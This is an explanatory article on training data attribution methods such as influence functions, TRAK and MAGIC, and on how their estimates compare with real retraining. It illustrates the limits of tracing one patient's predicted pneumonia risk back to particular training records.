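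Scores from different runs can disagree and still be correct, because the networks may depend on different records. A record changes the weights only to the extent that the network currently gets it wrong, and two networks may get different records wrong at the same point in training. But if a developer removes the top records on one network's list and trains a new network from scratch, the prediction may not change.

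Bae and colleagues found a deeper problem in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022). In networks that break the formula's assumptions, influence functions approximate something other than retraining. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) explains what they approximate instead. For the removal of a record, it is roughly the network that minimises

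(change in outputs on the training records) + (λ/2) · (distance from the finished weights)² − (1/n) · ℓ(z)

The last term rewards a larger error on record z, and the first two penalise any other change. The result is the finished network, slightly adjusted to fit that record less well. Real retraining starts from the beginning and may produce a quite different network.

The influence-function formula uses the finished weights and a set of records, but not the steps that produced the weights. If Søgaard's imaginary network had reached the same weights by a random draw instead of training, the formula would give the records the same scores, even though they had never affected the network. Influence functions therefore estimate a record's effect on the assumption that training used it in the ordinary way, and can't establish that the record shaped the network.

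### Scoring the estimates against real retraining

Researchers usually judge attribution methods by the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. They remove a random set of records, often 1% of the data, retrain the network and measure how the prediction for a test case changes. They also add up the method's scores for the removed records to get a predicted change. After repeating this for many random sets, they calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and real changes. A score of 1 means the method put the sets in the right order, and 0 means it did no better than guessing.

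Here is an invented example with only four sets, using changes in the woman's predicted risk.

| Records removed | Predicted change | Real change |
|---|---|---|
| Set A | +3 points | +4 points |
| Set B | +1 point | +0.5 points |
| Set C | 0 | +1 point |
| Set D | −1 point | −2 points |

The method swapped the order of sets B and C, so its LDS is 0.8. The score would be the same if every predicted change were ten times smaller, because LDS depends only on the order of the predicted changes. A method with a high LDS may therefore be badly wrong about whether removing some records would move a patient across a cut-off.

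The score also adds up the effects of individual records, which can fail when records duplicate one another. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives a case with four groups, in which the outcome needs at least one of the first two groups and at least one of the last two. Similarly, suppose two hospitals each supplied enough records of patients with asthma to teach the network the pattern. Removing either hospital's records alone would change nothing, so the two effects add up to zero, even though removing both hospitals' records would make the pattern disappear.

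A low LDS can also come from noise in the test. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) distinguishes between noise in retraining, which gives different outputs even on the same records, and noise in the attribution methods, many of which use random steps. Averaging over several runs reduces both.

TRAK, which Park and colleagues published in 2023, was one of the most successful methods by this measure. It compresses each record's long list of slopes into a short one by random projection, estimates the effect of leaving out each record, and averages the results over several trained networks. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) compared TRAK and EK-FAC with their new method. The two older methods scored about 0.25 on a network trained on small photographs, with 1% of the data removed. They did no better than guessing on Gemma-2B, a language model with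 about 2 billion weights.

*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) reports that TRAK scores were still informative when the researchers calculated them on untrained networks with random weights. These networks had learned nothing from any record, so the scores presumably reflected how similar the records were to the test case. Similarity can be a fair guide to influence, but it is not evidence of what happened in training.

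### Working back through the training run

MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's method, uses the steps that influence functions leave out. The developer saves the network's state at points during training. Starting from the finished network's output for one case, the program then works backwards through every step and calculates how the output would have changed if each record had counted slightly less at that step. Adding up the steps gives

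effect of record i = Σₜ (change in output per change in the weights after step t) × (change in those weights per change in the importance of record i)

In the one-weight model that took halfway steps, this gives the survivor's record an effect of −0.375 when it came last and 0 when it came first, the same values that removal gave.

In the tests where the older methods scored 0.25 and roughly zero, MAGIC scored 0.96 and 0.97. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) wrote their own version of the program and found a similar result after retraining a language model 400 times. MAGIC scored 0.983, SOURCE scored 0.387 and EK-FAC scored 0.257. SOURCE divides training into a few segments and approximates each one. The table adds results from two other 2026 papers, *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues) and *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues).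 Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further.

| Study | Network | Training that MAGIC traced | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Image network | Whole run, 1% removed | 0.96 |
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Language model, about 2 billion weights | Fine-tuning, 1% removed | 0.97 |
| Quirke and colleagues | GPT-2 language model | Fine-tuning | 0.98 |
| Chen and colleagues | Image network, 10 million weights | Whole run, 1% removed | 0.91 |
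| Chen and colleagues | The same image network | Whole run, 5% removed | 0.78 |
| Chen and colleagues | Language model, 92 million weights | Fine-tuning, 1% or 5% removed | Over 0.99 |
| Lee and colleagues | Language model, 86 million weights | Whole run | 0.17 to 0.22 |
| Lee and colleagues | Language model, 152 million weights | Four stretches of 100 steps | 0.86 to 0.99 |

The best scores come from fine-tuning, short stretches of training and a small image network. When Lee and colleagues tried to trace a language model's whole training run of 30,518 steps, 44.7% of the final scores were too large for the computer to represent. The quantity that MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4% to 0.5% at each step, which multiplies it by more than 10⁵⁰ over the run. Limiting the growth kept the scores within the range the computer could represent, but they barely predicted the results of retraining.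 That test used only 12 sets of removed records for each of two runs, so its exact results are uncertain.

Scores also fall as developers remove more data, because MAGIC assumes that a record's effect is proportional to its weight in training. In the invented table, the 900 patients with asthma in intensive care are about 8% of all patients, and they share a pattern, whereas the tests removed random sets. A high LDS in those tests therefore does not guarantee that MAGIC would predict the effect of removing these patients.

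MAGIC needs only modest computation for one patient. Ilyas and Engstrom put it at three to five times the computation of training the network once, or about 15 minutes on a single processor for their image network. TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower for a single case. But MAGIC needs a new backward pass for every case, while the computation for the other two hardly rises with the number of cases. Chen and colleagues tried to reduce MAGIC's computation with SPELL, which shares backward passes between cases. For 500 test images, SPELL used 100 passes instead of 500, but the LDS fell from 0.91 to 0.45. A hospital that wanted to trace every patient's score would have to choose between heavy computation and a poor estimate.

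MAGIC also requires training in which small changes to the data have predictable effects, which isn't true of many standard procedures. One workaround is to start tracing after a few hundred training steps, but this leaves out the effect of earlier data. The hospital also can't use MAGIC if it has only the finished network it bought, because the method needs the network's intermediate states from training, either saved or recreated.

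### This network or any network trained on these records

Removing records and training ten new networks shows what usually happens without those records. The woman with asthma got her score from one particular network. Ilyas and Engstrom show how the two questions differ by splitting the error of a prediction in two:

average of (prediction − one run's score)² = (prediction − average score)² + variance between runs

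A better attribution method can reduce the first term on the right, but not the second. In the invented case with a standard deviation of 5 points, even a perfect prediction of the average would typically miss a single network's score by about 5 points. The second term disappears if the developer fixes the starting weights, the order and every other random choice. With those choices fixed, MAGIC estimates how the same network would have turned out with different records.

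Even when the random choices are fixed, tiny changes early in training can make otherwise identical runs diverge, as the *Butterfly Effect* experiments showed. Removing almost any set of records might do the same, so a developer who repeats the original run without the 900 patients should also repeat it without 900 random ones. If the patient's score changes about as much in both cases, the result doesn't show an effect specific to asthma.

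Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, instead make the variation between training runs part of the answer. They treat the network from each run as a random draw from all the networks that the records could produce. A group of records can then matter by changing the average prediction, how much the predictions vary, or their whole distribution. In one small experiment, one record shifted the average most and another changed the distribution most. Removing the second record made the networks' predictions far more uncertain but moved their average only modestly.

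Similarly, removing a group of patients from the training data might leave our patient's average score at 6% but raise the standard deviation from 1 to 5 points. A comparison of averages would show no effect, even though those patients had kept her score low in almost every run. The LDS would miss this too, since it normally measures only effects on the average.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also defend influence functions against some of the earlier criticism. Removing one record from a large dataset changes the range of possible networks only slightly, so comparing two single runs mostly shows noise. They prove that, under certain conditions, the effects calculated by working through a training run approach those given by influence functions as training continues. The proof doesn't require a single best set of weights. In a small network that predicted the strength of concrete, the correlation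 between the two sets of effects reached about 90% late in training. This supports influence functions for small networks trained for a long time, but a language model that developers stop training early may not meet the conditions.

Groups of records give steadier results than single ones. Lee and colleagues trained their models on web text and four kinds of arithmetic exercise. When they changed the random seed or the training settings, the rankings of individual blocks of text correlated at 0.09 or less, but the same kinds of exercise had the largest effects every time. When they removed the worked examples and continued training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed random blocks instead. The worked examples had the same layout as the test problems, which may explain part of the difference. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across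 Language Model Pretraining* (2026) similarly found that the contributions of whole categories of text were broadly stable across starting weights and data orders, except in one run where training had gone wrong.

The patient's question is about one network, but she wants to know about a group of earlier patients, not the exact path of the training. If her predicted risk is close to 6% in almost every run with the 900 patients and close to 14% in almost every run without them, the answer for networks in general also covers hers, as long as the developer confirms that the hospital's network responds to the asthma entry in the same way. If the averages are 6% and 8% and single runs differ by 5 points, the developer might train a thousand networks and prove that the patients lower the average by 2 points, but still not show that they lowered the score in her network. To show that, the developer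 would need the original starting weights and order, and a one-run test.

### Uses on medical models

Obermeyer and colleagues retrained a model with a different label, and Zech and colleagues trained models on five sets of X-rays. Both groups directly tested how training data affected predictions, but neither tried to trace one patient's score to particular records.

Siyi Tang and colleagues scored individual training images in *Data valuation for medical imaging using Shapley value* (2021), which also concerned pneumonia on chest X-rays. Their method divides credit for a model's overall performance among its training images. An exact calculation would require training on every possible subset of the data, so they used an approximation. Removing the images with the highest values made the model worse at detecting pneumonia, while removing those with the lowest values made it better. The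 low-value images included more wrong labels. The scores are useful for cleaning a dataset, but an image that improves a model's overall performance may not have affected a particular patient's result.

MAGIC's high scores come from tests on everyday photographs, encyclopedia articles, children's stories and similar material. Hospital records have rarer patterns, more missing entries and outcomes that depend on treatment. A developer who wants to use MAGIC on a medical network should first remove a few groups of patients, retrain the network, and check that MAGIC predicted the changes. Quirke and colleagues' free software includes a program for this comparison.

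### From a list of records to a reason

Even if the method passes that check and lists the 100 records that did most to lower the woman's score, no single record explains much. If removing 900 patients raises her predicted risk by 8 points, each accounts for less than 0.01 points on average.

The developer has to work out what the records have in common. Suppose 80 of the 100 patients had asthma and 70 were women. The developer should compare these figures with the rest of the data. If 70% of all the patients were women, the number of women in the list is unremarkable, but the 80% with asthma is far above the 9% in the invented table. Asthma might still only accompany the feature that mattered, such as the inhaler entry. The list can suggest a group, but the developer should test the suggestion by removing that group and retraining the model.

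The developer should also look at the records that raised her score the most. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were more than twice as common among the most helpful blocks as in the whole dataset, and just as common among the most harmful ones. Patients with asthma could easily fill both of the hospital's lists, with those who lived lowering her score and those who died raising it. A doctor who saw only the records that lowered her score would get a one-sided picture of what the network had learned from.

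The features these records share don't explain why the patients survived. Even a perfect list of the records behind the prediction would show dozens of people with asthma who lived, but it wouldn't mention intensive care because the pneumonia records left it out. Nobody would think to remove the intensive-care patients as a separate group without knowing how the hospitals treated asthma.

The records are also other patients' confidential files, so the woman could not check the list herself. Removing the names might not hide who the patients were, because age, illnesses and date of admission can identify someone.
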